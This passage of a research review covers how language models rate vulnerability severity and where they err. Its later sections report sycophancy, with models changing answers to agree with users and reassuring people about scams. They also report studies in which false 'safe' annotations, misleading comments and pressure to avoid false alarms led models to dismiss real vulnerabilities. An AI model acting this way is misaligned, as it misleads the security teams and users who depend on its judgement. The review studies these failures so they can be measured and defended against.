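| Confidentiality | 45.4% | 76.1% | 56.5–74.0% | 56% |
| Integrity | 37.3% | 78.1% | 55.7–75.4% | 65% |
| Availability | 39.7% | 68.0% | 51.1–66.1% | 47% |

GPT-5's accuracy on Attack Complexity, 84.66%, was among its highest on any metric, but it was also its smallest gain over the baseline. Answering Low every time would have scored 83.85%, and the other five models all did worse than that. On Privileges Required, GPT-5 scored 71.61% against a baseline of only 49.51%, so it was getting a good deal of information from the text. The models tended to confuse None with Low on this metric, which can turn an 8.8 into a 9.8.

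A model can be reasonably accurate on each metric and still get few vectors entirely right. If GPT-5's errors on the eight metrics were independent, it would get all eight right for about 15% of flaws. The true share is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster on the same difficult flaws.

They also cluster across models. All six were wrong about Availability for 28.7% of the CVEs. GPT-5 was wrong for 32%, so about nine in ten of its Availability mistakes were on flaws that every other model also got wrong. (The corresponding figure for Attack Complexity, 17.9%, is higher than GPT-5's own error rate of 15.3%, so either one of them is a mistake or they come from different samples.)

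Because of this overlap, combining the models helped little. The researchers trained a second-stage classifier on the six models' answers and their level of agreement. Its average accuracy was 79.54%, compared with 78.55% for GPT-5 alone. Scope improved most, by 3 points, while half of the metrics gained less than 0.4 points.

### Training a small model on past scores

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of one task. Dixit and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini on 40,436 CVEs from 2022 and 2023, then tested it on 36,325 from 2024. The training took two and a half hours on one Apple chip.

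The simpler classifier they compared it with is a word-frequency baseline. It counts the words and two-word phrases in a description, gives more weight to those rare in other descriptions, and learns which go with which metric values.

| Result on 2024 CVEs | Fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini | Word-frequency baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Correct severity level | 69.9% | 67.1% |
| Exact vector | 48.8% | 44.1% |
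| Average size of score error | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Mean signed error | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| Recall on Critical flaws | 76.9% | 73.3% |
| Recall on Low flaws | 11.4% | 6.2% |

Answering Medium every time would have given the correct severity level for 48.6% of these flaws. Counting words raises that to 67.1%, and the language model adds only another 2.8 points. CVE descriptions are formulaic, and much of the information about severity is in stock phrases such as "SQL injection". A product advertised as 70% accurate on this task may therefore be only about three points better than counting words.

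Recall is the share of flaws at a given reference level that the system also puts at that level. The fine-tuned model's recall on Low flaws was only 11.4%, and its scores for them were off by 2.9 points on average. These errors hardly affect its overall accuracy, since Low flaws made up less than 2% of the data, but they matter a great deal to a team deciding which flaws can safely wait. When the researchers gave rare levels more weight in training the word-frequency classifier, its recall on Low flaws rose from 6.2% to 19.2%, but its recall on Critical flaws fell from 73.3% to 57.1%.

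The positive signed error means the model over-rated flaws on average. It labelled 7,568 flaws Critical, compared with 4,800 in the NVD, and fewer than half of its Critical labels matched the NVD's.

A quarter of all the model's vectors had exactly one wrong metric, which was Privileges Required in 38% of these cases and Availability in 17%. The model also almost never rated Availability Low, doing so for 0.2% of the test flaws, compared with 9.0% in the NVD's ratings.

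This small model was right about Privileges Required for 78.8% of flaws, compared with 71.6% for GPT-5 in the other study. The two tests used different flaws and labels, so the gap doesn't show that the small model is better at reading descriptions. It had learned how a single body scores flaws, while GPT-5 had to match the scores of many bodies after seeing two examples.

Marchiori and colleagues also compared general models with a classifier they trained on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. None of the seven general models, most of them small, scored above 48% on Privileges Required, about what a rater could get by giving the same answer every time. The classifier scored 73% on that metric and 81% on average, compared with an average of 74% for Gemma 3, the best general model. Using Gemma 3 for three metrics and the classifier for the other five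 raised the average to 83.5%.

That comparison favors the trained classifier because the researchers tested the general models on the newest 1,000 CVEs but the classifier on a fifth of their whole collection, which went back to 2002. They also appear to have chosen which system to use for each metric after seeing the results, so the combined figure is probably a little high.

Sanvito and colleagues conclude that general models are a useful addition when there are few labelled examples to train on, and the only workable option when there are none, such as when a new version of CVSS comes out. Dixit and colleagues did not test their model on CVSS 4.0, and it would need retraining to produce vectors in that format.

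### From metrics to a score

A system can predict the severity level directly or calculate it from the metrics. For the word-frequency classifier, both methods gave the correct level for 67.1% of flaws, but their mistakes differed. Calculating the level found 73.3% of the Critical flaws, compared with 50.7% for direct prediction. It also produced more false alarms, as 45.4% of its Critical ratings matched the NVD's, compared with 52.1% for direct prediction.

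Dixit and colleagues also trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its metric predictions were worse overall, and calculating levels from them lowered its accuracy from 66.9% to 64.0%.

### What inflates test results

A test measures scoring ability only if the model has to work out the answer. If the prompt includes the CVE identifier, the model may instead recall the published vector from its training data. In *From Description to Score*, adding identifiers for 1,000 CVEs greatly increased accuracy, so the researchers left them out of the main test. Existing scores can be looked up, so a test should show how the model handles flaws that nobody has scored yet.

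Near-duplicate descriptions cause a similar problem. They are common because vendors reuse template sentences. If a tester splits the CVEs at random, one copy may land in the training set and another in the test set, and the system can score the second by repeating the score it memorized for the first. A time-based split, which trains on older CVEs and tests on newer ones, avoids most of this problem.

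Dixit and colleagues tested their fine-tuned model on 1,000 CVEs from 2022 and 2023, held back at random. It got the severity level right for 76.3% and the exact vector for 63.9%. On CVEs from 2024, it got 69.9% and 48.8%. Duplicates may not explain the whole drop, because the researchers had chosen the version of the model that did best on those 1,000 CVEs, and both flaws and scoring habits may have changed by 2024. But a user scoring new flaws faces all of these problems at once, so the lower figures are a better guide to the accuracy to expect. Dixit and colleagues decline to compare their results with VLAI, an earlier model with a reported severity accuracy of over 82%, because its makers used a random split.

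A general model can still recognise a description from its training data when the identifier is left out, a problem known as contamination. Dixit and colleagues avoided this by using a model whose training data reportedly ended in October 2023, and Marchiori and colleagues by testing on CVEs from March 2025 onward. The CVEs in *From Description to Score* date from 2024 or earlier, so GPT-5's training data may well have included many of them along with their scores.

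It is unclear how much overlap between training and test data affects the results. Pan and colleagues found that general models did poorly despite this overlap. Ullah and colleagues cite a 2026 study of prioritization in which models did better on flaws published after their training data ended, the opposite of what memorization would produce.

Contamination makes these results harder to update. GPT-5, the newest model in these comparisons, came out in August 2025, and frontier models have improved greatly since then. Rerunning the tests on a late-2026 model would show little, because its training data probably includes nearly all of the tested CVEs and their scores. An uncontaminated test needs flaws newer than the model's training data, and NIST has been scoring fewer of those since April 2026.

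### Scoring from code

A company may want a severity score before anyone has written a description. *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning* (Rodriguez-Cardenas, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a case study with Cisco, tested models on scoring vulnerable C and C++ code samples from a public dataset, each 50 to 300 characters long. It focused mainly on models that a company can run on its own machines, so that its code stays private.

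The study measured mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and reference scores. The reference scores had a standard deviation of about 1.8, so guessing the average score for every sample would have given an error of about 3.2 (1.8 squared). The study recommends CodeLlama2-7B, a small Meta model from 2023, whose error was around 7 in its better configurations, about twice the error from guessing the average. The best result, 3.08, came from GPT-4o mini with three examples and a strict output format.

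The study does not support the researchers' view that small local models perform acceptably at this task. A few lines of code seldom show whether an attacker can reach that code over the internet or needs an account first. Newer models would probably do better, especially with access to the rest of the program, but they would still lack this information if given only the snippet.

### Gathering more evidence

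Pan and colleagues instead gave the model more to read. Their system, EAVA, works from the original bug reports on GitHub, which people usually write before the CVE description exists. One report described how the Nextcloud desktop program changes folder permissions when it synchronises folders. From the report alone, Attack Vector could plausibly be Local, Adjacent or Network. But Nextcloud is a cloud storage service, which points to Network, the value the NVD chose.

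EAVA uses a general model to summarise long pieces of code, screenshots and the project's homepage. A fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024, then picks a value for each metric and lists the clues behind its choice. The researchers collected 6,446 reports, trained the system on the oldest 80% and tested it on the newest 10%. The table gives the weighted F1 for severity, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines the share of flaws at each severity level that a system identifies with how often the system is right when it assigns that level.

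| System | Severity F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with examples | 0.405 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with examples | 0.572 |
| ProEVA, the best earlier trained classifier | 0.587 |
| EAVA with similar past cases in the prompt instead of fine-tuning | 0.584 |
| EAVA without code summaries | 0.634 |
| EAVA without project information | 0.646 |
| EAVA without screenshots | 0.658 |
| Full EAVA | 0.672 |

Fine-tuning contributed more than any single kind of evidence. Replacing fine-tuning with similar past cases lowered performance by 0.088, even though that version used a much larger model. Removing the code summaries lowered performance by 0.038. The researchers suspect that long code distracts the model, so the summaries may help as much by shortening the report as by explaining it.

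The full system costs about three cents per report. Most of that pays for a final step that finds similar past flaws for the analyst to look at and doesn't affect the rating.

Eight security practitioners then checked EAVA's ratings and evidence for 40 flaws, or 320 metric values. EAVA had matched the NVD on 284 of them. Of the 36 it got wrong, participants chose the NVD's value for 12. The researchers take this as a sign that EAVA is unlikely to mislead people, but participants missed the NVD's value for the other 24. Everyone saw EAVA's answer before giving their own, so the study can't show whether EAVA misled them or they were unsure themselves.

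In 18 of those 24 cases, the researchers judged that the public information was not enough to determine the value or that the NVD's own value was doubtful. One concerned a flaw in how a program unpacks ZIP files. The NVD had rated Availability High, though the report on the flaw mentioned no effect on availability. EAVA and Snyk's commercial database both chose None.

### Whether missing facts set the ceiling

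*From Description to Score* concludes that better descriptions would improve scoring more than better classifiers would, because the models make the same mistakes and combining them barely helps. Shared mistakes are consistent with this conclusion but don't prove it, since a shared misunderstanding could also cause them. On the stored cross-site scripting flaws, for instance, the general models mostly got Scope wrong without examples, while ProEVA got all 72 right from the same reports. The reports therefore contained the necessary information, but the general models had not learned how FIRST wants people to score that kind of flaw.

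The researchers also asked GPT-4o why it had misclassified some of the CVEs, and its answers cited missing information and ambiguous wording. These answers are weak evidence, because a model's explanation of its mistake may not reflect the actual cause.

The link between a description's length and accuracy is better evidence that missing facts matter. The fine-tuned model in the study by Dixit and colleagues got the severity level right for 61.7% of the shortest quarter of descriptions and about 74% of the longest half. *From Description to Score* found no strong correlation between length and accuracy. Both findings can be true if extra words help only up to a point, as the first study suggests, because a test for a straight-line relationship can miss a gain that levels off.

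Some descriptions omit information needed to score the flaw. The description of CVE-2024-0057 is only the names of three Microsoft products followed by "Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability", so neither a person nor a model could tell from it what access the attacker needs. In another case, web sessions in a Palo Alto Networks product did not always expire. The NVD scored the flaw 8.8 because it judged that the attack required a user to do something. The description doesn't mention this requirement, and the fine-tuned model scored the flaw 9.8.

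How accurately a system can score a flaw therefore depends on what it can read. Examples, rules and fine-tuning can teach a model the scoring conventions, and newer models may need less of this help. These methods can't supply a fact missing from the description, but a model that can open the vendor's advisory, the patch or the source code might find it. EAVA improved modestly with extra evidence, though it used only the report and the project's homepage. Some disagreement will remain even with perfect evidence, because some reference labels are wrong.

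Automated scoring is still useful for the many flaws that would otherwise have no score. The model that Dixit and colleagues trained takes about half a second per flaw on a laptop-class chip, so it is practical for sorting a backlog. The researchers warn users not to rely on its Low ratings or its values for Privileges Required, and to have someone check any flaw it scores 9.8 before moving it to the front of the queue.

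## Whether ratings lean toward alarm or reassurance

The model that Dixit and colleagues fine-tuned leaned mildly toward alarm on short CVE descriptions, with an average signed error of +0.33. The lean seems to be stronger on bug bounty reports, the long accounts that outside researchers submit when they find a flaw. These reports include steps to reproduce the flaw, code that demonstrates it and a description of the harm it could do, written by someone who usually earns more if the rating is high.

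### Over-rating in bug bounty reports

*Narratives Mislead* tested eight models on 240 reports from the bug bounty platform Huntr. The reference label for each report was the score from a full CVSS vector that the vendor and the researcher had agreed on. The models included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, the largest Llama 3.1 and four small open models, all released by early 2025. Each model got up to four kinds of prompt, with or without a worked example and with or without instructions to reason through the metrics, for a total of 30 setups.

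| Result | Best of the 30 setups | Worst of the 30 setups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct severity level | 49.58% | 13.33% |
| Scored above the reference label | 45.4% | 91.0% |
| Scored below the reference label | 7.2% | 47.9% |
| Wrong by two or more levels | 5.0% | 41.6% |

Always answering Medium would have been right for 39.17% of the reports. A word-frequency baseline was right for 42.92% when it predicted the score and 36.25% when it predicted the level directly. With 240 reports, each figure is uncertain by about six points either way, so the best setup was barely distinguishable from the better baseline result. Fine-tuning a small model on other reports raised accuracy to 56.25%, but the researchers chose the training settings using the same 240 reports, so that figure is probably too high.

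Overall, the models overrated severity far more often than they underrated it, though perhaps not in every setup. The lowest over-rating figure (45.4%) and the highest under-rating figure (47.9%) may come from the same setup, which would then have erred about equally in both directions.

The lean toward alarm was clearest for Low reports. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 Low reports, and seven of the eight models labelled too many reports High. The models differed on Critical reports. GPT-3.5 labelled 46 reports Critical and Qwen2.5-7B labelled only two, when the correct number was 43. Qwen2.5-7B therefore under-rated nearly all of the Critical reports and over-rated nearly all of the Low ones.

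The researchers point out that a high rating needs only one plausible route to serious harm, while a low rating requires that no such route exists. Reports rarely rule one out, so an unsure model will tend to rate severity higher even if nothing in its training favours alarm.

### Three causes of over-rating

To find out why the models scored flaws too high, the researchers read the models' explanations for four reports. They picked three at random and added the only report labeled None. They found three recurring mistakes, all of which raise the score.

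Models rated possible harm as if it had been demonstrated. One report described a flaw that lets an attacker overwrite files on a server, and mentioned that the attacker could then gain control of the server. The reference vector rates Confidentiality as None because the flaw itself reveals no data, but every model that gave a usable rating rated it High. The explanation in DeepSeek-R1's output was that overwriting files lets the attacker run code, which lets the attacker read data.

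That reasoning has some basis, since attackers do combine steps in this way. FIRST limits such chains to consequences the analyst is confident of, but the researchers acknowledge that CVSS does not define exactly where to stop. They suggest stopping at what the attacker can do immediately after exploiting the flaw.

Models also mistook large harm for harm that crosses an authorisation boundary, which the Scope metric records. In one example from the CVSS 3.0 specification, a flaw in Microsoft Word lets an attacker compromise all of a computer's system files. The correct Scope is Unchanged because Word and the files it opens fall under the same authority, but all eight models answered Changed. GPT-4o argued that the damage passed from the application into the operating system. For a typical flaw that gives an attacker full control when a user opens a malicious document, this mistake raises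 the score from 7.8 to 8.6.

A newer frontier model answered Unchanged. The example appears word for word in the specification, so the model may have remembered the answer.

The third mistake was to assume the worst case when facts were missing. A report on a flaw in a software library may omit whether the programs that use the library pass it data from the internet or only from local users. Models often wrote that such information was missing but still chose the more severe value. GPT-4o explicitly called this conservative.

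This mistake would help explain why accuracy was low for flaws whose severity depends on context. For flaws that let users upload dangerous files, the median accuracy across setups was 28.6%, compared with 62.5% for access control flaws. Most types had few reports, so small differences between them mean little.

Some of these worst-case ratings may be correct. FIRST's reasonable-worst-case rule also applies to library code, where it can justify rating Attack Vector as Network. A model's Network rating on this basis would follow the rule, even if the vendor and researcher had agreed on Local.

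### A report form that separates claims from evidence

Since the reports themselves invite these mistakes, the researchers designed a form that separates what a report demonstrates from what it only claims.

| Field | Content | Metrics it informs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The affected component and whose authority it runs under | Scope |
| 2 | Where the input enters, who controls it and, for a library, which program would realistically call it | Attack Vector, Privileges Required |
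| 3 | Preconditions, such as settings, a login or an action by the victim | Attack Complexity, Privileges Required, User Interaction |
| 4a | The capability the attacker gains | Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability |
| 4b | The effect the demonstration actually produced | Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability |
| 5 | Consequences the reporter claims, quoted word for word | None |
| 6 | For each metric, the facts the report leaves open | Any |
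| 7 | A summary of the evidence, without attack code | None |

They tried the form on four reports with two newer Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and the more capable Claude Opus 5.5. Opus could also consult the CVSS specification and run calculations. A model filled in the forms.

One of the four reports concerned an application that lets someone change an account's e-mail address without entering the password. That person might then take over the account by requesting a password reset, but the reporter never claimed this. When Opus read the original report, it inferred the takeover, rated Confidentiality and Integrity High, and scored the flaw 6.1. When it read the form, it still mentioned a possible takeover but rated both metrics Low and scored the flaw 4.2. Those two changes alone would have lowered the score to about 3.5 under the CVSS formula, so Opus must also have rated some other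 metric more severely.

Whether the form made Opus more accurate depends on the reference score. The NVD scored this flaw 3.5, while Huntr published a score of 8.1, which counts the takeover. With the form, Opus's over-rating relative to the NVD score shrank from 2.6 points to 0.7, but its under-rating relative to Huntr's score grew from 2.0 points to 3.9.

The wording of the form also affects the rating. In an earlier version, field 5 stated that the reporter had not claimed a takeover, and the score fell to 2.4, so one true sentence on the form could shift a rating by almost two points.

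On other reports, the form made ratings too low. Opus scored a code injection flaw 9.8 from the original report and 7.8 from the form, because field 2 described a local caller. The published scores were 9.4 and 9.8. Haiku scored the file-overwriting flaw only 4.0 from the form, because it counted the harmless file the demonstration created and ignored the attacker's ability to overwrite others.

The form was more useful for showing what was uncertain. Across the four reports, Haiku marked 10 metric values as undetermined when it read the originals and 26 when it read the forms. A person can look up the missing facts or apply a fixed policy to the undetermined values. But field 4a would give researchers paid by severity an obvious place to exaggerate, so someone would need to check it against the evidence.

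### How far the finding reaches

The main test provides little evidence of how accurate frontier models are in late 2026. The researchers argue that capability makes little difference, because DeepSeek-R1 did no better than GPT-4o, but both models are now old. Opus 5.5 calculated every score correctly, which some older models had not. But it also inferred a takeover that nobody had claimed, so at least the first cause can persist in a much stronger model. Four reports are too few to show how often this happens.

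They are also too few to show how much each cause contributed to the over-rating in the main test. The researchers did not count the three mistakes across all 240 reports.

The labels are another weakness because they came out of negotiations between vendors and researchers, whose financial interests are opposed. If vendors tended to win, part of the apparent over-rating would come from labels that were too low. Huntr and the NVD disagreed on three of the four reports in the case study, and nobody has measured how far independent analysts would disagree on the rest.

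*Prompting the Priorities* (2025) found a similar lean toward alarm on a different task, where every model tended to recommend more urgent SSVC labels than the reference labels.

### Real bugs dismissed as harmless

There is less evidence on how often models under-rate severity than on how often they over-rate it. The few relevant studies mostly test whether models can tell if code is vulnerable at all. That task overlaps with rating severity, because dismissing a real vulnerability amounts to rating it None.

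One study that does measure severity found errors in both directions. *Decoupled Smart Contract Audits* (2026) trained small open models to rate flaws in smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. The models tended to answer Medium. Even the best one rated 21 of the 34 High flaws Medium and only 11 High. It also rated 11 of the 30 Low flaws Medium, and several larger models rated nearly all of them Medium. Always answering Medium would have been right 55.56% of the time, and one fine-tuned model with 33 billion parameters had exactly that accuracy.

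Over-ratings and under-ratings partly cancel out in an average signed error. The model that Dixit and colleagues trained over-rated flaws on average but rated 23% of Critical flaws below Critical. Judging which way a model leans therefore requires its errors at each severity level as well as the average.

The clearest case of a strong model erring toward reassurance comes from filtering the warnings of static analysers, which look for bugs in code without running it and raise many false alarms. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 200 warnings about Android device drivers, 40 of which pointed to confirmed bugs. They tested several systems in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 decided which warnings to dismiss.

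| Who made the final decision | False alarms dismissed (of 160) | Real bugs dismissed (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in the coding agent Codex | 124 | 18 |
| The same, with instructions to avoid missing bugs | 123 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 in BugLens, an earlier filtering system | 127 | 14 |
| A static analyser, on a test program written by GPT-5.5 | 102 | 0 |

Codex could search the complete source code and was allowed to abstain. Even so, 18 of the 142 warnings it dismissed (13%) were about real bugs. Telling it to be careful lowered that share to 8%.

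An earlier model-based filter and human reviewers had both wrongly dismissed the warning about one of the bugs, where a driver's check on user input misses negative numbers but looks sufficient. The driver receives a number from a user, rejects it if it is greater than 16, and then uses it to decide how many entries to write into a list with 16 places. It first stores the number in a format that allows negative values, which pass the check. It then converts the number to a shorter format, in which some negative values become large positive ones.

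In the system that missed no bugs, GPT-5.5 writes a small program that sets up the suspicious code, and a conventional analyser checks whether any input could trigger the error. The warning stays unless the analyser can rule the error out. This left 58 false alarms for people to read, compared with 36 for the standard Codex setup.

Nearly all the confirmed bugs came from two groups of drivers, so the exact rates may not apply to other software. Not all models err this way. GPT-5.4 mini, a weaker model, dismissed only four real bugs in BugLens but failed to dismiss 132 of the 160 false alarms.

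### When the text calls the code safe

Models often read someone else's opinion along with the code or report. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested how models respond when that opinion is wrong. They took C and C++ functions with known vulnerabilities and their patched versions, and attached notes in the style of a static analyser. Some notes gave false reassurance that vulnerable code contained a safety check, and others gave a false warning that patched code lacked one. For comparison, they also showed the models the same functions with true notes about the same lines.

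When given false assurances, DeepSeek's chat model detected 64% of vulnerable functions, down from 75%. False warnings raised its accuracy on patched functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because they led it to look for and find the supposedly missing check.

Liu and Gao then tested seven newer models. False assurances significantly lowered detection in four of them, by 13 to 19 points. False warnings did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the study's eleven configurations. All the models came from Chinese companies, and the seven newer ones ran with reasoning mode switched off. The effect may also be smaller than these figures suggest, since the drop was 8 points for each of the two most-tested models when the researchers pooled several sets of functions.

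When asked separately to check each note against the code, DeepSeek's model rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false warnings. During ordinary audits, however, it disputed false assurances in only 28% of its answers, compared with 80% for false warnings. Unlike a warning, which gives the model something to search for, an assurance suggests that the search is already done.

Changing the instructions did not reliably help. A prompt that described the assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% on the functions used to develop it, but on new functions the gain was 7 percentage points and not statistically significant. A team that tries several prompts on the same few examples could easily overestimate a prompt's benefit.

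Checking the notes in a separate step worked better. The model first compared each claim with the code, then received a list of the claims the code contradicted before making its decision. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised DeepSeek's detection rate when the notes gave false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model's gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

Vague assurances can also lower detection rates. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) told eight models that an automated analysis had marked the code "SAFE". Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate was about 12 points lower than with a neutral prompt, and about 2 points lower when they told it instead that the code had passed its pre-merge security checks. GPT-5.2 detected about as many vulnerabilities after a "SAFE" verdict as without one.

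However, Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, added misleading comments to 100 code samples and found no significant effect on vulnerability detection by eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The result suggests that strong models don't automatically accept what a comment claims, though a test of that size could miss an 8-point drop in detection.

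For severity ratings, the obvious counterpart is a vendor advisory that calls a flaw minor or the attack impractical, but none of these experiments tested one. Until someone does, it would be prudent to have the model verify such claims separately before it rates the flaw.

### When the user wants reassurance

Users can also signal which answer they would prefer. When Shahriar and colleagues told models that recognising safe code keeps development running smoothly and avoids delays from false alarms, the detection rate fell by an average of 25 points compared with the neutral prompt. Warning them that a missed vulnerability could lead to a serious breach hardly changed the rate, perhaps because models already associate this task with breaches.

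All eight models detected fewer vulnerabilities with the first sentence than with the second. The gap was 14 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 21 for GPT-5.2.

Another pair of prompts changed the task slightly. Asking models to verify that code follows secure coding guidelines lowered detection by 4 points, and asking them to identify violations raised it by 16.

Whenever a prompt made models flag more vulnerable functions, they also flagged more safe ones at almost exactly the same rate, so the higher detection rates did not reflect better judgement. Half of the C and C++ functions were vulnerable, and so were roughly half of those the models flagged, which is about what random flagging would achieve. The models had to explain each answer in ten words or fewer, which may have hurt their performance. But the pattern suggests that wording mainly changes how readily a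 model flags code. A team can use wording to trade missed vulnerabilities for false alarms, or the reverse, but probably not to reduce both.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) measured it in detecting code smells, which are signs of poor design in a program. When the prompt confidently stated a false assumption, models changed up to 72% of their answers, and in some tests they accepted the assumption more than 90% of the time. Code smells are more a matter of opinion than vulnerabilities are, so models may be less sycophantic about security.

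A model's agreement can do further damage if the user acts on it. In the user study *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked with a chatbot on faulty machine-learning code. Those who relied on a more sycophantic version were more likely to make unhelpful changes. *HelpBench* (2026), a test of security advice for ordinary users, gives the example of someone who loses money because a model reassures them that a scam is legitimate.

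Agreeing with the user can also lead to false alarms. *Secure Coding with AI* (2025) describes a function that was already safe, but every model tested changed it when asked to find security problems. In a case the researchers reviewed in September 2025, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no unnecessary changes, so newer models may be less prone to this.

A model that changes its answer after hearing from the user may be responding to real evidence rather than being sycophantic, as *BASIL* (2025) points out. If a user writes that the affected server has no network connection, the model should lower its estimate of the risk, though not the base score. If the user writes that a release is due on Friday and the flaw had better be minor, the model should change neither. A tester could add each sentence to the same flaw description and compare the results. None of the studies above ran this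 test on severity ratings, so how much a hopeful user can lower a CVSS score remains unknown.

### When the harm takes several steps

Attackers can combine several modest flaws into a serious attack, and a list of separate scores doesn't show this. *Thinking in Graphs* (2026) describes a system that records how each weakness in a network leads to others. In its example, three weaknesses were rated Medium on their own, including one scored 5.9 and one scored 6.8. The system raised all three to Critical because each opened a path to full control of the network.

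The original scores measure severity, while the promoted ratings measure risk on one particular network, so the original scores were not wrong. The promoted ratings are also less useful for ranking than they might appear, because every confirmed weakness in the example led to the same outcome.

Models do not always find such connections without help. In *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark for simulated attacks, models judged each weakness by its own effect and overlooked that an attacker had to use one before another would work. Models made the opposite mistake with the bug bounty reports, where they followed chains of consequences too far. This may be because the reports spelled out the next step, while the models had to discover it in the simulated attacks. Stronger models can work out short chains themselves, as Opus 5.5 did with the e-mail change.

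The same problem arises within a single program when the cause of a flaw lies far from where it does damage. A model that sees only part of the code may find nothing wrong because the evidence is elsewhere. *ChainVul* (2026) compared showing models only the code a patch had changed with showing them the code along the whole chain of causes. For flaws whose causes extended beyond the patched code, showing the whole chain improved F1, a combined measure of missed flaws and false alarms, by 7.5% to 13.0%.

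### What each error costs

Under-rating a flaw usually does more harm than over-rating one, because an attack on an unpatched system does more damage than an unnecessary urgent fix. If deferring a dangerous flaw does 20 times as much harm as urgently fixing a harmless one, an urgent fix is the better choice when the probability that the flaw is dangerous, p, is above about 5%. Deferring the flaw does 20p units of harm on average and fixing it does 1 − p, so fixing does less harm when p is above 1/21.

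This seems to justify a strong lean toward alarm only if the team has time to fix every flaw above the threshold. Suppose there are 100 flaws, 10 of them dangerous, and the team can fix only 20. The team picks them at random from the flaws that a model marks urgent. One model marks 60 flaws urgent, including all 10 dangerous ones. Another marks 25, including 9 of the dangerous ones.

| | Model that marks 60 | Model that marks 25 |
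|---|---|---|
| Share of urgent flaws that are dangerous | 17% | 36% |
| Dangerous flaws fixed, on average | 20 × 10/60 = 3.3 | 20 × 9/25 = 7.2 |
| Dangerous flaws left unfixed | 6.7 | 2.8 |
| Total cost, counting a needless fix as 1 and a deferred dangerous flaw as 20 | 150 | 69 |

The first model lists every dangerous flaw as urgent, yet the team using it fixes fewer than half as many of them as the team using the second. Fixing 20 flaws chosen at random would remove 2 dangerous ones on average. The 5% rule calls for an immediate fix for every flaw on either urgent list, but when time is limited, fixing one flaw leaves less time for the others. The team would need time for 57 fixes before the longer list led to more dangerous flaws being fixed, assuming that a team using the shorter list spent any leftover time on flaws picked at random from the rest.

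Over-rating does less harm if the model still ranks the flaws well. If it rated every flaw one point too high, the order would stay almost the same, and a team working from the top would lose little. Some flaws would still land on the wrong side of fixed cutoffs, such as the payment card industry's limit of 4.0. The models in the bug bounty study damaged the ranking more than a uniform error would, because they moved nearly all of the Low reports into the same levels as more serious ones.

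People are also more likely to notice an over-rated flaw than an under-rated one. An engineer who starts work on an over-rated flaw may see that it is harmless and correct the rating. An under-rated flaw goes to the bottom of the queue, where it may not be examined. In the example, a reviewer who checked all 25 flaws rated urgent would still miss the tenth dangerous one, which is among the other 75.

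## Checking a model's ratings of flaws it found itself

A flaw that a model rates too low is even easier to overlook when the model also found it, because nobody else may know it exists. This became a practical problem in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered the model so good at finding flaws that it initially limited access to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

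In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave copies of the model a project's source code in an isolated environment and asked them to find a vulnerability. Each copy read the code, ran the program to check suspected flaws and wrote a report with steps to reproduce the flaw it found. Another copy then judged whether the flaw was real and interesting, which filtered out trivial ones. Anthropic sent the most severe findings to professional reviewers before telling the maintainers.

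The model therefore had far more information than a two-line CVE description provides. But source code doesn't show how customers install a program or who has accounts on it, and the model's own assessment of a flaw helped determine whether a person would look at it.

### Two results for Mythos Preview

By April, Anthropic's contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports. Carlini and colleagues found that the contractors gave the same severity level as the model in 89% of them (about 176) and came within one level in 98%. About 18 reports differed by one level and about four by more.

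A month later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave a less favorable result. The model had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, of which it rated 6,202 High or Critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202.

| Reviewers' verdict | Findings | Share of all 1,752 | Share of the 1,587 real ones |
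|---|---|---|---|
| Real, and High or Critical | 1,094 | 62.4% | 68.9% |
| Real, but less severe | 493 | 28.1% | 31.1% |
| Not a real vulnerability | 165 | 9.4% | – |

The 62.4% figure is more useful for a team planning its workload, since about four in ten of the findings marked urgent turned out not to be. The 68.9% figure better measures how well the model judges severity, because it excludes flaws that didn't exist.

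Sampling error does not explain the gap between April and May, since it is about four points either way for the April figure and two for the May figure. The change in the definition of agreement does not explain it either. The definition was looser in May, when a Critical finding that reviewers lowered to High was counted as a confirmation rather than a disagreement, as it had been in April.

The April reports may have included a larger share of Medium and Low ratings, but that alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Suppose the April contractors confirmed High and Critical ratings at the May rate of 68.9% and agreed with every lower rating. Overall agreement could then reach 89% only if no more than 35% of the reports were rated High or Critical. Anthropic was sending its reviewers the most severe findings, so the actual share was probably much higher.

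A more likely explanation is that the flaws were different. The April work concentrated on memory errors such as buffer overflows, which testing tools can confirm automatically and Anthropic's researchers knew well. The findings published since then also include login bypasses and database injection flaws, whose severity depends more on what access an attacker already has. The reviewers may also have applied different standards, and the April figure may leave out reports that proved false. The published totals are not detailed enough to separate these causes.

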